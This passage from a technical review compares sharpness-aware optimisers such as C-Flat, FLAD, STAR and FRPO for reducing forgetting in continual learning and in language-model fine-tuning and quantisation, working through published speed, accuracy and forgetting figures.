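| Version | Images per second | Share of ordinary speed | Average accuracy |
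|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 166.67 | 100% | 91.92 |
| C-Flat | 44.25 | 26.5% | 92.15 |
| With stored parts | 67.20 | 40.3% | 92.08 |
| With a growing interval as well | 74.63 | 44.8% | 92.03 |
| With the trigger as well | 102.74 | 61.6% | 92.25 |

The speeds are consistent with the number of gradient evaluations per step. With stored parts and k = 5, a step takes 2.4 evaluations on average, so the expected speed is 42% of ordinary speed. For the growing interval, it is 45%. The trigger method, however, runs faster than its pseudocode allows. The pseudocode computes both g and g₀ at every step, which would limit the method to half of ordinary speed. The code must therefore skip g₀ on some steps, and Li and colleagues do mention that the trigger allows plain gradient descent in certain stages.

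Turbo ran at 2.0 to 2.3 times C-Flat's speed across the five methods that Li and colleagues tested on pretrained networks, and at 2.1 to 2.7 times for networks trained from scratch. Li and colleagues also describe it in their text as about twice as fast. The abstract's "1.0× to 1.25× faster than C-Flat" agrees with the table, where Turbo processes 2.3 times as many images per second, if the abstract counts only the additional speed, so that 1.0× faster means twice as fast.

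Accuracy hardly separates the methods on EASE. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison over shuffled task orders:

| Optimiser | Share of ordinary speed | Accuracy after the last task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 87.49 ± 0.32 |
| SAM | 52.0% | 87.61 ± 0.27 |
| LookSAM | 79.6% | 86.99 ± 0.28 |
| C-Flat | 26.5% | 87.69 ± 0.50 |
| C-Flat Turbo | 61.6% | 87.74 ± 0.20 |

C-Flat needs almost four times as much computation as ordinary training and improves accuracy by 0.2 points, less than the spread between runs. LookSAM is less accurate than ordinary training. Li and colleagues attribute the small gains of SAM and LookSAM to the pretrained weights already lying in a flat region. Tables in their paper give average accuracies from 92.06% to 92.36% for what appears to be the same Turbo setting, a range about as wide as the gain over ordinary training.

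Turbo does better on networks trained from scratch. With MEMO on a ResNet-18, accuracy after the last task was 29.19% for ordinary training, 30.76% for C-Flat and 32.24% for Turbo, which ran at 78% of the speed of ordinary training. With iCaRL, the accuracies were 41.23%, 42.47% and 42.84%.

Much of the benefit may come from the trigger rather than from C-Flat's extra term. AE-SAM, an earlier method that uses a running statistic to select the steps at which it applies plain SAM, reached 92.03% average accuracy on EASE at 67.5% of the speed of ordinary training. On L2P, which learns prompts for a pretrained network, AE-SAM reached 89.70% at 73.3% of ordinary speed, while Turbo reached 89.78% at 59.4%. When Li and colleagues raised Turbo's threshold so that it ran at 93% of ordinary speed, its accuracy on EASE fell to 91.86%, no better than ordinary training.

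### Choosing which steps to perturb

An earlier paper by largely the same group examined which steps matter most. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *C-Flat++*, used C-Flat for part of training and ordinary gradient descent for the rest, in either order:

| Share of steps with C-Flat | Images per second | Average accuracy, C-Flat first | Average accuracy, C-Flat last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,717 | 69.13 | 69.13 |
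| 25% | 1,776 | 69.43 | 69.91 |
| 50% | 1,305 | 69.91 | 70.21 |
| 75% | 1,060 | 70.15 | 70.53 |
| 100% | 939 | 70.79 | 70.79 |

Perturbing the weights late in training helps more than perturbing them early. Applying C-Flat to a quarter of the steps gained 0.78 points when those steps came at the end of training and 0.30 when they came at the start. This is plausible for forgetting, since only the region where the weights end up matters to the next task. It also suggests confining SAM to the end of pretraining.

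C-Flat++ automatically chooses which steps to perturb. At each step it compares ‖g‖² with a reference curve, A/(1 + exp(−k(i − i₀))), where i counts the steps, k sets how quickly the curve rises and i₀ is its midpoint. It takes a C-Flat step if ‖g‖² is higher and an ordinary step otherwise. It also shifts the level A towards the gradient norms it observes. In the same experiment, C-Flat++ perturbed 25.1% of the steps and reached 70.39%, keeping about three quarters of C-Flat's gain, while processing 1,766 images per second.

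The gradient norm is an imperfect guide to sharpness. Far from a minimum, the norm can be large because the loss is steep, even where it has little curvature. Near a minimum the norm is more informative, because the gradient of a small batch is then mostly noise, and that noise tends to grow with the curvature.

Across seven continual-learning methods and eight settings, C-Flat gained 1.2 points on average, and C-Flat++ gained 1.0 while perturbing only 24% to 31% of the steps. Li and colleagues (2025) put C-Flat++'s computation at 30% of C-Flat's, but that counts only the perturbed steps. If a quarter of the steps take four evaluations and the rest take one, the average is 1.75 per step, or 44% of C-Flat's four. In the speed test, C-Flat++ took 53% of C-Flat's time.

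With MEMO on CIFAR-100, C-Flat++ also reached a flatter solution than C-Flat, with a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 2.64 at the end compared with 6.25. However, it was slightly less accurate.

### Cheaper and noisier ascent steps

Computing the ascent step on fewer examples also saves time. *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021) reports that using 20% of the batch for SAM's ascent step gave the same accuracy and added only 20–40% to the training time, instead of 100%. Taking the ascent step on a different batch removed all of SAM's benefit. Eskandar and colleagues did not try this for STAR, but using a fifth of the buffer batch for the ascent step would cut STAR's work from about 2 to 1.6 times that of plain rehearsal.

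The failure with a different batch suggests that SAM depends on the part of the gradient that is specific to the current batch. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sharpness*, build their method, FLAD, on this. They treat the batch gradient ĝ as a direction common to all the data plus noise from the particular batch, and perturb the weights only along the noise. Since the full gradient is too expensive, FLAD approximates it by a running average m of past batch gradients. The ascent step is

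δ = ρ(ĝ − σm)/‖ĝ − σm‖,

where σ is a constant that stands in for the cosine of the angle between ĝ and the full gradient. FLAD treats the steepness term of C-Flat in the same way.

The subtraction is only approximate. If the noise is as long as the full gradient and at right angles to it, the cosine is 0.71. Removing the common direction completely would require a coefficient of 1, so 29% of it remains.

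Chen and colleagues tested the idea in ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using only the steepness term. Perturbing along the noise gave the best accuracy, and perturbing along the full gradient did worse than the original method. The worst-case account does not easily explain this, because the full gradient is the first-order worst direction for the whole dataset, yet removing it from the perturbation improved accuracy. The result fits the finding by Luo and colleagues that SAM's benefit in small batches comes largely from a penalty on gradient noise.

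In continual learning, FLAD had a higher average accuracy than both ordinary training and C-Flat in all 24 combinations of six base methods and four task splits. Its mean lead over C-Flat was 0.7 points. Many of the 24 leads were smaller than the spread over three runs, but a lead in every combination is unlikely to be due to chance.

FLAD needs two forward and four backward passes per step, the same as C-Flat, so it reduces computation only when used in some of the epochs. Using it in 30% of them takes 1.9 backward passes per step on average, about half as many as using it throughout. Chen and colleagues report that using it in 10–20% of the epochs already brought a significant gain over ordinary training, and in many cases matched or beat using it in every epoch.

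### Spending the same computation elsewhere

A fair test would give every method the same training time. Foret and colleagues came close to this for SAM on single tasks by training their baselines for up to twice as many epochs as SAM. Such comparisons are rare in continual learning.

Li and colleagues (2025) come closest to a comparison at equal computation. They used C-Flat on every fifth step, which takes 1.6 times as much computation per epoch as ordinary training, but trained for only 60% of the usual epochs. The total is therefore 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96 times that of ordinary training, and they report better accuracy in slightly less time. Their fastest version gained 1.51% over ordinary training. They also found that 100 epochs of C-Flat beat 170 epochs of other optimisers, but this comparison is less informative because the C-Flat run still used more than twice as many gradient evaluations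 as the ordinary one.

Chen and colleagues claim that, for plain rehearsal on CIFAR-100, 20 epochs of FLAD beat 50 epochs of C-Flat and 200 epochs of the other optimisers. Measured by evaluations, FLAD takes 80 units of work, compared with 200 for both C-Flat and ordinary training.

Neither paper reports ordinary training with the same shortened schedule, so part of the gain could come from stopping sooner. Shorter training usually hurts in machine learning, but it can help in continual learning because the weights move less on a new task and the network trains on its few stored images less often.

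There is no equal-compute comparison for STAR. Plain rehearsal with STAR took 106 minutes on CIFAR-10, in which time plain rehearsal alone could have trained for about 110 epochs per task instead of 50, though the extra training might not have helped, for the same reasons. A regulariser that takes less compute, such as information maximisation, is a stronger alternative. Information maximisation needs no extra gradient evaluations and usually beat STAR in the tests by Alssum and colleagues.

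The other alternative is a larger buffer, which adds no training time because the buffer batch stays the same size. STAR's published accuracies allow a rough estimate of how much extra storage would match the regulariser's accuracy gain. The estimates in the table come from interpolating between the baseline results at different buffer sizes, on a logarithmic scale.

| Base method and dataset | Buffer with STAR | Buffer needed for the same accuracy without STAR |
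|---|---|---|
| Plain rehearsal, CIFAR-10 | 100 | about 320 |
| Plain rehearsal, CIFAR-100 | 500 | about 1,120 |
| Plain rehearsal, miniImageNet | 1,000 | about 1,340 |
| DER++, CIFAR-10 | 200 | about 310 |
| DER++, CIFAR-100 | 500 | about 640 |
| DER++, miniImageNet | 1,000 | about 1,750 |

In these settings, STAR helps as much as making the buffer 1.3 to 3.2 times as large. The uncertainty in the copied baselines carries over to these estimates. In other settings, STAR gives almost no improvement.

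An uncompressed CIFAR image takes about 3 kB, so going from 100 to 320 stored images adds less than 1 MB. STAR needs a second copy of the model's weights during training, which for a ResNet-18 takes as much memory as about 14,500 such images, more than a quarter of the CIFAR-10 training set. On these benchmarks, storing more data is the better first step where it is allowed. STAR's extra computation makes more sense where something other than storage, such as a privacy rule, limits how many old examples can be kept.

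## Pretraining language models so that later fine-tuning forgets less

A rehearsal buffer helps only if whoever does the later training has the old data, and the developer of a language model can't count on that. After the developer has pretrained the model on billions or trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), someone else may fine-tune it on code or instructions, or quantise it, which means storing its weights at lower precision to make it smaller and faster. Both change the weights and can damage what the model learned in pretraining. Watts and colleagues therefore use SAM during pretraining to protect against this damage. Their setting has one long first task, one later change and no buffer.

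### Catastrophic overtraining

Longer pretraining can improve a language model but leave it worse after fine-tuning. This matters because developers usually choose the pretraining recipe with the lowest loss on held-out text, assuming that a better base model will still be better after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They used the same instruction data for every checkpoint and tuned the learning rate separately for each. The base model improved throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint that had seen 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion, and about level with the one that had seen 1.5 trillion. They call this catastrophic overtraining.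 They did not find it in a model with 7 billion parameters, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. When they added Gaussian noise of a fixed size to the weights of models with 15 to 90 million parameters, the noise raised the loss more in models that had been pretrained for longer. With more pretraining, the loss after adding noise first fell and then rose, because this sensitivity eventually grew faster than the base model improved.

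A two-layer linear network of width d shows how this can happen. It learns the features of its data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ removes an error of σ², but it also makes the network more sensitive to noise in its weights, so that noise of standard deviation s adds about 2ds²σ to the loss. Learning the feature therefore lowers the loss under noise only if σ is greater than 2ds². With d = 100 and s = 0.05, the threshold is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the loss under noise by 0.5, while learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06.

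### A frontier instead of a single checkpoint

Watts and colleagues pretrained OLMo-style models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text. Their baseline was AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, with a learning rate that fell along a cosine curve. The SAM runs also used AdamW for the outer step, but with the gradient computed at the ascent point, with ρ = 0.05. Both used the learning rate that gave AdamW the lowest pretraining loss. They then fine-tuned the models on five datasets: StarCoder (code), GSM8K and StackMathQA (mathematics), Tülu-3 (instructions) and MusicPile (music).

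Watts and colleagues fine-tuned each base model at many learning rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻², because the learning rate affects both how much the model learns and how much it forgets. Comparing a single fine-tuned checkpoint from each base model would be misleading, since at a very low rate the weights hardly move and almost any base model looks robust. For each run, they recorded the loss on held-out fine-tuning data and the loss on held-out pretraining data. The learning-forgetting frontier consists of the runs that no other run from the same base model beats on both losses.

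Suppose two models are fine-tuned at the same learning rate. Model A ends with a fine-tuning loss of 2.70 and a pretraining loss of 3.6, while model B ends with 2.65 and 3.8. B has learned more and forgotten more, so neither is clearly better. If A can reach a fine-tuning loss of 2.65 only at a higher learning rate that raises its pretraining loss to 4.0, B is the better base model for reaching that fine-tuning loss.

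### What SAM changed

The largest reported gain was for the model with 60 million parameters, pretrained on 192 billion tokens. When it was fine-tuned to the same loss on StarCoder, its pretraining loss rose by 0.5 if it had been pretrained with AdamW and by 0.1 if it had been pretrained with SAM, which is 80% less forgetting. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose by about 65% with AdamW and 11% with SAM. SAM also gave a better trade-off between pretraining and fine-tuning loss at the other model sizes and on the other datasets. The gains were smallest on Tülu-3, and Watts and colleagues think this is because it is closer to the pretraining text. The SAM base models had a similar or slightly worse pretraining loss, so the advantage appeared only after the weights changed.

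The gap on StarCoder widened as the token budget grew from 12 to 192 billion. For a model with 60 million parameters, that is 200 to 3,200 tokens per parameter, far more than the roughly 20 that a 2022 analysis recommended for the best use of compute. The 80% figure therefore comes from a heavily overtrained model. Such ratios do occur in practice, though. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter.

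Watts and colleagues tested whether SAM forgets less only because it trains more slowly, so that its models stop before they become fragile. They compared models that had the same pretraining loss before fine-tuning. They chose a fine-tuning loss that every model could reach, then took the lowest pretraining loss among the runs that reached it. SAM still forgot less. On three of the five datasets, the AdamW models began to do worse after fine-tuning once their base loss had fallen to about 3.43, while the SAM models kept improving over the same range. This is good evidence against the early-stopping explanation and suggests that SAM delays overtraining.

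The benefit of pretraining with SAM also adds to that of EWC. When Watts and colleagues fine-tuned with EWC, the model pretrained with SAM still had a better frontier than the one pretrained with AdamW.

SAM also protected against weight changes that involve no training. At 24 billion tokens, 4-bit quantisation raised the pretraining loss by 0.14 for AdamW and 0.08 for SAM. At the largest budgets, the increase was two to three times smaller with SAM. The pattern was the same for Gaussian noise, which Watts and colleagues scaled in each layer to between 0.9% and 2.5% of the layer's norm. This is within the range of relative radii that Eskandar and colleagues used for STAR. The effect of random noise depends on average curvature, which small-batch SAM should reduce, so this result is less surprising than the fine-tuning result.

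### Flatter models from the learning rate alone

A higher learning rate can also limit curvature, without any inner maximisation. On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues observed that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, then hovers there. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training raises this limit and allows sharper solutions. The relationship is less certain for language models, because AdamW adapts the step size to each weight.

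The experiments by Watts and colleagues fit this account. They tried peak learning rates up to 3 × 10⁻³, ten times the rate that minimised the pretraining loss, and the frontier on StarCoder improved with each increase. They also varied the annealing period, the final part of training, when the learning rate falls from a constant value to a tenth of it. Annealing over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, but annealing over the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best frontier.

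These changes need no extra compute. Watts and colleagues don't report a comparison between SAM and AdamW with a higher peak learning rate, so part of SAM's advantage might disappear against a baseline tuned for the same purpose. A fair test would tune the learning rate of both optimisers for the frontier instead of the pretraining loss.

Other groups have found the effect of annealing in larger models. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, estimated sharpness by adding Gaussian noise to the weights and measuring the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the noise, which is close to the random-perturbation version of STAR's loss. They studied two open models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining. Sharpness was flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the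 rate fell. Forgetting in SmolLM3 jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling learning rate, not just the number of tokens, drives overtraining, though they concede that their evidence is correlational.

Quantisation gives similar results. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, studied open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In SmolLM3, the quantisation error stayed roughly constant for about ten trillion tokens, then rose sharply as the learning rate fell. They also trained a 160-million-parameter model on budgets from 10 to 100 billion tokens, and the error after annealing was about the same for every budget.

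This seems to conflict with Springer and colleagues' finding that sensitivity grows with the number of tokens, since all their small models ended with a learning rate of zero. The schedule may explain the difference, because Springer and colleagues used a cosine schedule, in which a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that quantisation error grew noticeably with the token budget under a cosine schedule, but more slowly or not at all when the rate stayed constant until a final decay.

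One could go further and not lower the learning rate at all. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters this way. Their pretraining loss was higher than with the best decaying schedule, by 0.071 and 0.127 respectively, but after instruction tuning they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher on average than the best alternative. The first gain is small, but the second suggests that the effect doesn't vanish at 8 billion parameters. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, report that a stronger penalty on large weights can likewise make the base model worse but the fine-tuned model better.

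### SAM only while the learning rate falls

If most of the fragility appears during annealing, SAM may be needed only there. Watts and colleagues pretrained a 60-million-parameter model with AdamW and switched to SAM for the last 10% of steps, as the learning rate fell. SAM doubles the compute for each step, so this adds about 10% to the total, compared with 100% for SAM throughout. The model had a better frontier on StarCoder than one trained with AdamW throughout on the same schedule, and it degraded less under 4-bit quantisation. The switch recovered much of the benefit of using SAM for the whole run. Watts and colleagues called this recipe sharpness-aware warmup-stable decay in an earlier workshop version. Their result agrees with the one for C-Flat on images, where perturbing the weights late in training helped more than perturbing them early.

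Watts and colleagues then tested the idea on OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. They continued training for 50 billion tokens with a falling learning rate, once with AdamW and once with SAM. Because this phase was only about 1% of training, SAM added about 1% to the total compute. They chose fine-tuning settings so that both models reached the same fine-tuning loss, and measured forgetting as the drop in average score on ten benchmarks.

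The base model trained with SAM was slightly weaker, scoring 42.9 against 43.2. It forgot 31% less than the standard model when fine-tuned on MetaMath, 22% less on StackMathQA and 35% less on Tülu-3. It showed no gain on MusicPile, where the small models had shown some of their largest gains, and Watts and colleagues don't know why. They measured both models' drops from 43.2, which slightly disadvantages SAM. MetaMath consists partly of rewritten training questions from GSM8K, one of the ten benchmarks, so the average drop after fine-tuning on MetaMath reflects learning as well as forgetting.

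The SAM model lost 40% less of its average score when quantised to 4 bits, but most of this gain comes from one benchmark. The last column below is calculated from the published scores.

| Model | All ten benchmarks | GSM8K | Average of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, full precision | 43.2 | 44.0 | 43.1 |
| AdamW, 4-bit | 38.9 | 21.6 | 40.8 |
| SAM, full precision | 42.9 | 42.5 | 43.0 |
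| SAM, 4-bit | 40.6 | 35.2 | 41.2 |

Quantisation halved the AdamW model's score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, while the SAM model lost only 7 points. On the other nine benchmarks, SAM reduced the drop in score by about 17%. Protecting multi-step reasoning could be valuable, but the evidence comes from a single benchmark and apparently one training run per optimiser, which is too little to show how general the effect is.

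### A worst case over policies in reinforcement learning

Watts and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning or preference training, which updates a model using people's or models' judgements of answers. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) applies a min-max idea to reinforcement learning to help the model retain what it learns there during later fine-tuning. The method, FRPO, modifies GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and makes the better ones more likely.

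Let π be the model's distribution over answers and r the reward. FRPO maximises

min over Q with KL(Q, π) ≤ ε of E r,

where E averages over prompts and over answers drawn from Q, a model that later fine-tuning might produce. The limit ε applies to the KL divergence averaged over prompts. STAR limits the change in the weights and looks for the largest change in predictions, while FRPO limits the change in predictions and looks for the largest fall in reward.

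This inner problem has an exact solution. The worst Q multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(−r/λ), which shifts probability towards low-reward answers. For a fixed λ, the quantity to maximise for each prompt becomes

−λ log E exp(−r/λ),

with the average now over the model's own answers. No ascent step is needed, so FRPO takes no more compute than GRPO. A smaller λ puts more weight on bad answers. Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 0.7, while another earns 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. GRPO prefers the second, which averages 0.8. With λ = 0.5, the second is worth only 0.59, so FRPO prefers the first. With λ = 2, it is worth 0.76 and wins again.

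When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula depends only on p, the probability of a correct answer, and favours raising p on prompts the model already answers well. With λ = 2, a small rise in p counts about 1.65 times as much near p = 1 as near p = 0. FRPO may therefore work in such cases largely by making the model more consistent on problems it can already solve.

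Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO and with FRPO, and both versions scored 73.0% on a mathematics test. They then fine-tuned both on code, and the mathematics score fell to 42.3% for the GRPO version and 64.5% for the FRPO version with λ = 2. Their coding scores were almost equal, at 62.5% and 62.4%, so FRPO didn't retain more mathematics by learning less code. Every λ from 0.1 to 4 did better than GRPO by at least 11 points.

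Sabbaghi and colleagues also compared FRPO with GRPO plus SAM on whether models keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on mathematics. GRPO plus SAM preserved more of the refusal behaviour than GRPO alone but less than FRPO. The researchers used SAM's default radius of 0.05 but swept λ for FRPO, so tuning the radius might narrow the gap.

There may be less forgetting to prevent when the later stage is reinforcement learning. Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues trained models of 1.2 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics with GRPO in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026). The models' average scores on six other benchmarks changed by between −1.0 and +0.7 points. There seem to be no published tests of preference training after sharpness-aware pretraining.

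### Less forgetting and better final models

Less forgetting doesn't necessarily mean a better fine-tuned model. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) recommends fine-tuning with the optimiser used in pretraining because this gives the best trade-off between learning and forgetting. When Zhao and colleagues tested the idea with AdamW and Muon, a newer optimiser, matching the optimisers reduced forgetting of the pretraining text but didn't improve the final benchmark scores. Using more Muon steps in fine-tuning increased forgetting at a fixed learning rate, but it generally raised the scores.

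This matters for the SAM results because Watts and colleagues measured forgetting in their small models only as a rise in pretraining loss. The test on OLMo-2-1B is more informative because it uses benchmark scores, but it includes only one model. Extra pretraining can still improve the fine-tuned model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) reports that, after fine-tuning, the best overtrained checkpoints beat those trained with the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, although the best ratio was somewhat lower than for the base models.

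Forgetting also depends on how fine-tuning proceeds. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each to the same training loss at different learning rates, and lower rates preserved more of the models' general abilities. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less damage from overtraining when training moves gradually from the pretraining loss to the instruction-tuning loss. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead mixes post-training data into pretraining, which helped a 135-million-parameter model retain what it learned from that data through later fine-tuning. Loss smoothing requires pretraining data during fine-tuning, and early exposure requires the post-training data in advance. SAM during annealing requires neither, so it is better suited to models that other people will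 modify.

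## Whether real later updates stay where the regulariser protects

Every method so far prepares the network for small changes around its present weights, assuming that this also prepares it for the change Δ that later training will make. The assumption fails if later training moves the weights so far that the loss near the old solution no longer predicts the loss at the new one. It also fails if the weights move in a direction in which the method did little to flatten the loss.

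### When training leaves the neighbourhood

*Local vs Global Continual Learning* (Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) classifies methods by how they approximate the loss on old tasks. Local methods use information about the network at the end of each old task. EWC is local because it stores θ* and an estimate of the curvature there. Global methods use nothing that depends on the old solution. Plain rehearsal is global because a random sample of old images approximates the old loss equally well wherever the weights are.

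A local approximation is accurate only near the solution it came from. Each old task therefore has a region of weights where the approximation error is tolerable, and a local method works only if later training stays in the overlap of all these regions. Lanzillotta and colleagues call this the locality assumption. They argue that methods favouring flat minima, such as FS-DGPM, also succeed only when learning stays local, because the benefit of flatness follows from the quadratic approximation at the old solution.

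They tested the assumption by deliberately violating it. They trained six methods on five CIFAR-10 tasks, ten Tiny ImageNet tasks and twenty tasks of handwritten digits rotated by different angles, varying only the learning rate. Higher rates moved the weights further from their starting point. The table gives forgetting in percentage points at the lowest and highest rates (0.0001 and 0.1, or 0.001 and 0.1 for the digits).

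| Method | Type | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Local | 32.6 → 43.6 | 39.3 → 58.8 | 15.4 → 22.6 |
| OGD | Local | 27.3 → 37.7 | 40.8 → 59.6 | 16.1 → 30.0 |
| iCaRL | Local | 2.5 → 5.1 | 1.6 → 13.8 | not run |
| Plain rehearsal | Global | 10.4 → 6.5 | 19.8 → 31.8 | 2.6 → 9.1 |
| A-GEM | Global | 13.4 → 20.6 | 38.3 → 54.1 | 12.2 → 16.1 |
| SI | Global | 27.2 → 33.8 | 48.4 → 12.9 | 16.1 → 10.8 |

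Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) stores gradients of the network's outputs at the end of each task and keeps later updates at right angles to them. A-GEM uses stored examples to block updates that would raise the loss on earlier tasks. Synaptic intelligence (SI) resembles EWC but recentres its penalty on the latest weights after every task.

The local methods forgot more at the highest rate in all eight comparisons, as the locality assumption predicts. The global methods had no consistent pattern, but they also forgot more in six of their nine comparisons, so the two groups differ less than the classification suggests. EWC, a local method, was also an exception on CIFAR-10, where its forgetting was lowest at a rate of 0.05, though the spread between runs was very large.

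An experiment on iCaRL gives cleaner evidence. After each task, iCaRL chooses the images it buffers by using the features of the network it has just trained. This makes it local. When Lanzillotta and colleagues replaced this choice with random sampling and changed nothing else, the extra forgetting at high learning rates almost disappeared.

But the learning rate also affects how well the networks learn new tasks. At the lowest rate they learned poorly, so they had less to forget. On Tiny ImageNet, adding EWC's forgetting to its final accuracy suggests that its accuracy on each task just after learning it was about 50% at the lowest rate and at least 70% at the highest. That difference is about as large as the rise in forgetting. Despite forgetting more, EWC had a higher final accuracy at the highest rate (17.2%) than at the lowest (13.1%).

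The experiment doesn't directly test SAM or STAR, because none of its six methods searches for a worst-case perturbation. The closest test is a smaller experiment on the rotated digits, which used the stable regime of Mirzadeh and colleagues. Networks trained in that regime forgot less than those trained in the plastic regime at every learning rate, although forgetting in both grew with the rate. Flatness may still help, then, when the weights move further. But the weights in the stable regime also settled quickly into a fixed region, so smaller weight changes may explain part of the advantage.

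### Protection that training renews at every step

The locality objection is weaker for STAR than for methods without a buffer, because STAR records nothing at the end of an old task and recentres its ball on the current weights at every step. Similarly, Lanzillotta and colleagues classify GEM, from which A-GEM derives, as global because it rebuilds its approximation of the old loss from the current network after each update.

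The ball moves with the weights after each update, so it only has to cover the distance to the next one. For a layer of norm 10 and γ = 0.01, the ball's radius is 0.1. A step with learning rate 0.03 and a gradient of norm 1 moves the layer by 0.03, which is well inside the ball.

This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. A moving ball limits how much each update can change the predictions, but thousands of small changes in the same direction can add up to a large one, which only the rehearsal loss can correct. Lanzillotta and colleagues also note that large steps can hurt GEM, even though it is global, because its approximation at each step is linear. STAR is probably sensitive to large steps too, since its ball has a fixed relative size.

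The objection applies fully to SAM without a buffer, as in the experiments by Mehta and colleagues, and to sharpness-aware pretraining. Both stop flattening the old loss before later training begins, so the protection is not renewed.

### Radii in use and distances travelled

Few papers report how far the weights move between tasks. *Weighted Ensemble Models Are Strong Continual Learners* (2023) gives the Euclidean distance between consecutive task solutions for a pretrained vision transformer. It compares SLCA, which fine-tunes the network slowly, with its own method, CoFiMA, which averages the old and new weights after each task. *STABLE* (Li, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) gives the distance for LoRA, a common type of adapter, and compares Adam with its own optimiser, also called STABLE.

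| Setting | Distance moved in one task |
|---|---|
| SLCA, CIFAR-100 | 3.17 |
| SLCA, 200 bird species | 2.86 |
| CoFiMA, CIFAR-100 | 2.00 |
| CoFiMA, 200 bird species | 1.67 |
| LoRA with Adam, ImageNet-R | about 1.0 to 3.2 |
| LoRA with STABLE, ImageNet-R | 0.08 to 0.10 |

SAM's usual radius is 0.05, so the vision transformer moved 33 to 63 times as far as SAM would have searched. It did so even though it started from pretrained weights, which *Weighted Ensemble Models Are Strong Continual Learners* expects to keep the weights close together. The adapter distances are measured over a much smaller set of weights, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. STAR's radius grows with the size of the weights, so it may come closer to real distances. For a weight vector of length 60, γ = 0.05 gives a radius of 3, but γ = 0.001 gives only 0.06.

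A later update longer than the radius ρ may still be protected, because ρ is only the distance at which SAM evaluates the loss. If SAM lowers the curvature and the loss stays roughly quadratic, the benefit extends beyond ρ.

Lanzillotta and colleagues tried to measure how far the quadratic approximation holds. They moved a CIFAR-10 network away from its solution along its ten sharpest directions and along random ones, then compared the rises in loss. The ratio grew with distance up to about 1,000, then fell to 1. They concluded that the approximation is reasonably accurate in a large neighbourhood.

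That conclusion seems too strong. Around the minimum of an exactly quadratic loss, both rises grow with the square of the distance, so their ratio would stay constant, not grow. A distance of 1,000 is also probably several times the length of the network's whole weight vector. But the result does suggest that directions that are sharp at the solution remain the damaging ones far beyond SAM's radius, so flattening them could still help after a long move.

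The bound ½λmax‖Δ‖² is too loose to be useful at these distances. Foret and colleagues measured a largest eigenvalue of 1.0 after SAM training on CIFAR-10. With that value, the bound allows the loss to rise by as much as 5.0 after a move of 3.17, which is more than the total loss of 4.6 for a network that guesses uniformly among 100 classes. Whether the network forgets after such a move depends on the curvature in the direction of the move.

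### The direction of the move

The distance the weights move from an old task's solution predicts forgetting poorly on its own. *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020) compares networks trained on five tasks in sequence with networks that kept training on all the tasks so far. After five tasks, the jointly trained weights were further from the first task's solution than the sequentially trained weights were, but the jointly trained network forgot less because its weights had moved in a direction that did less harm to performance on that task.

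The most direct evidence on the direction of later updates comes from the Hessian analysis by Watts and colleagues, who had found that SAM pretraining reduces forgetting in language models. They used 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on code. For each run, they computed the quadratic prediction ½ΔᵀHΔ from the actual weight change Δ and compared it with the pretraining loss after fine-tuning.

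The prediction usually overestimated the loss. It was accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates and after short pretraining, but became too high as the learning rate or pretraining length increased. It was also more accurate for models pretrained with SAM than for those pretrained with AdamW. Since the quadratic term is roughly an upper bound on forgetting, reducing it reduces the worst forgetting to expect.

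However, a loose upper bound is weak evidence for the mechanism. SAM's advantage was largest at 192 billion tokens, where the quadratic prediction was least accurate. If the predicted losses of two models are both far too high, they can differ considerably even when the real losses are similar. The analysis is consistent with the curvature explanation but doesn't show that curvature accounts for the size of the gain.

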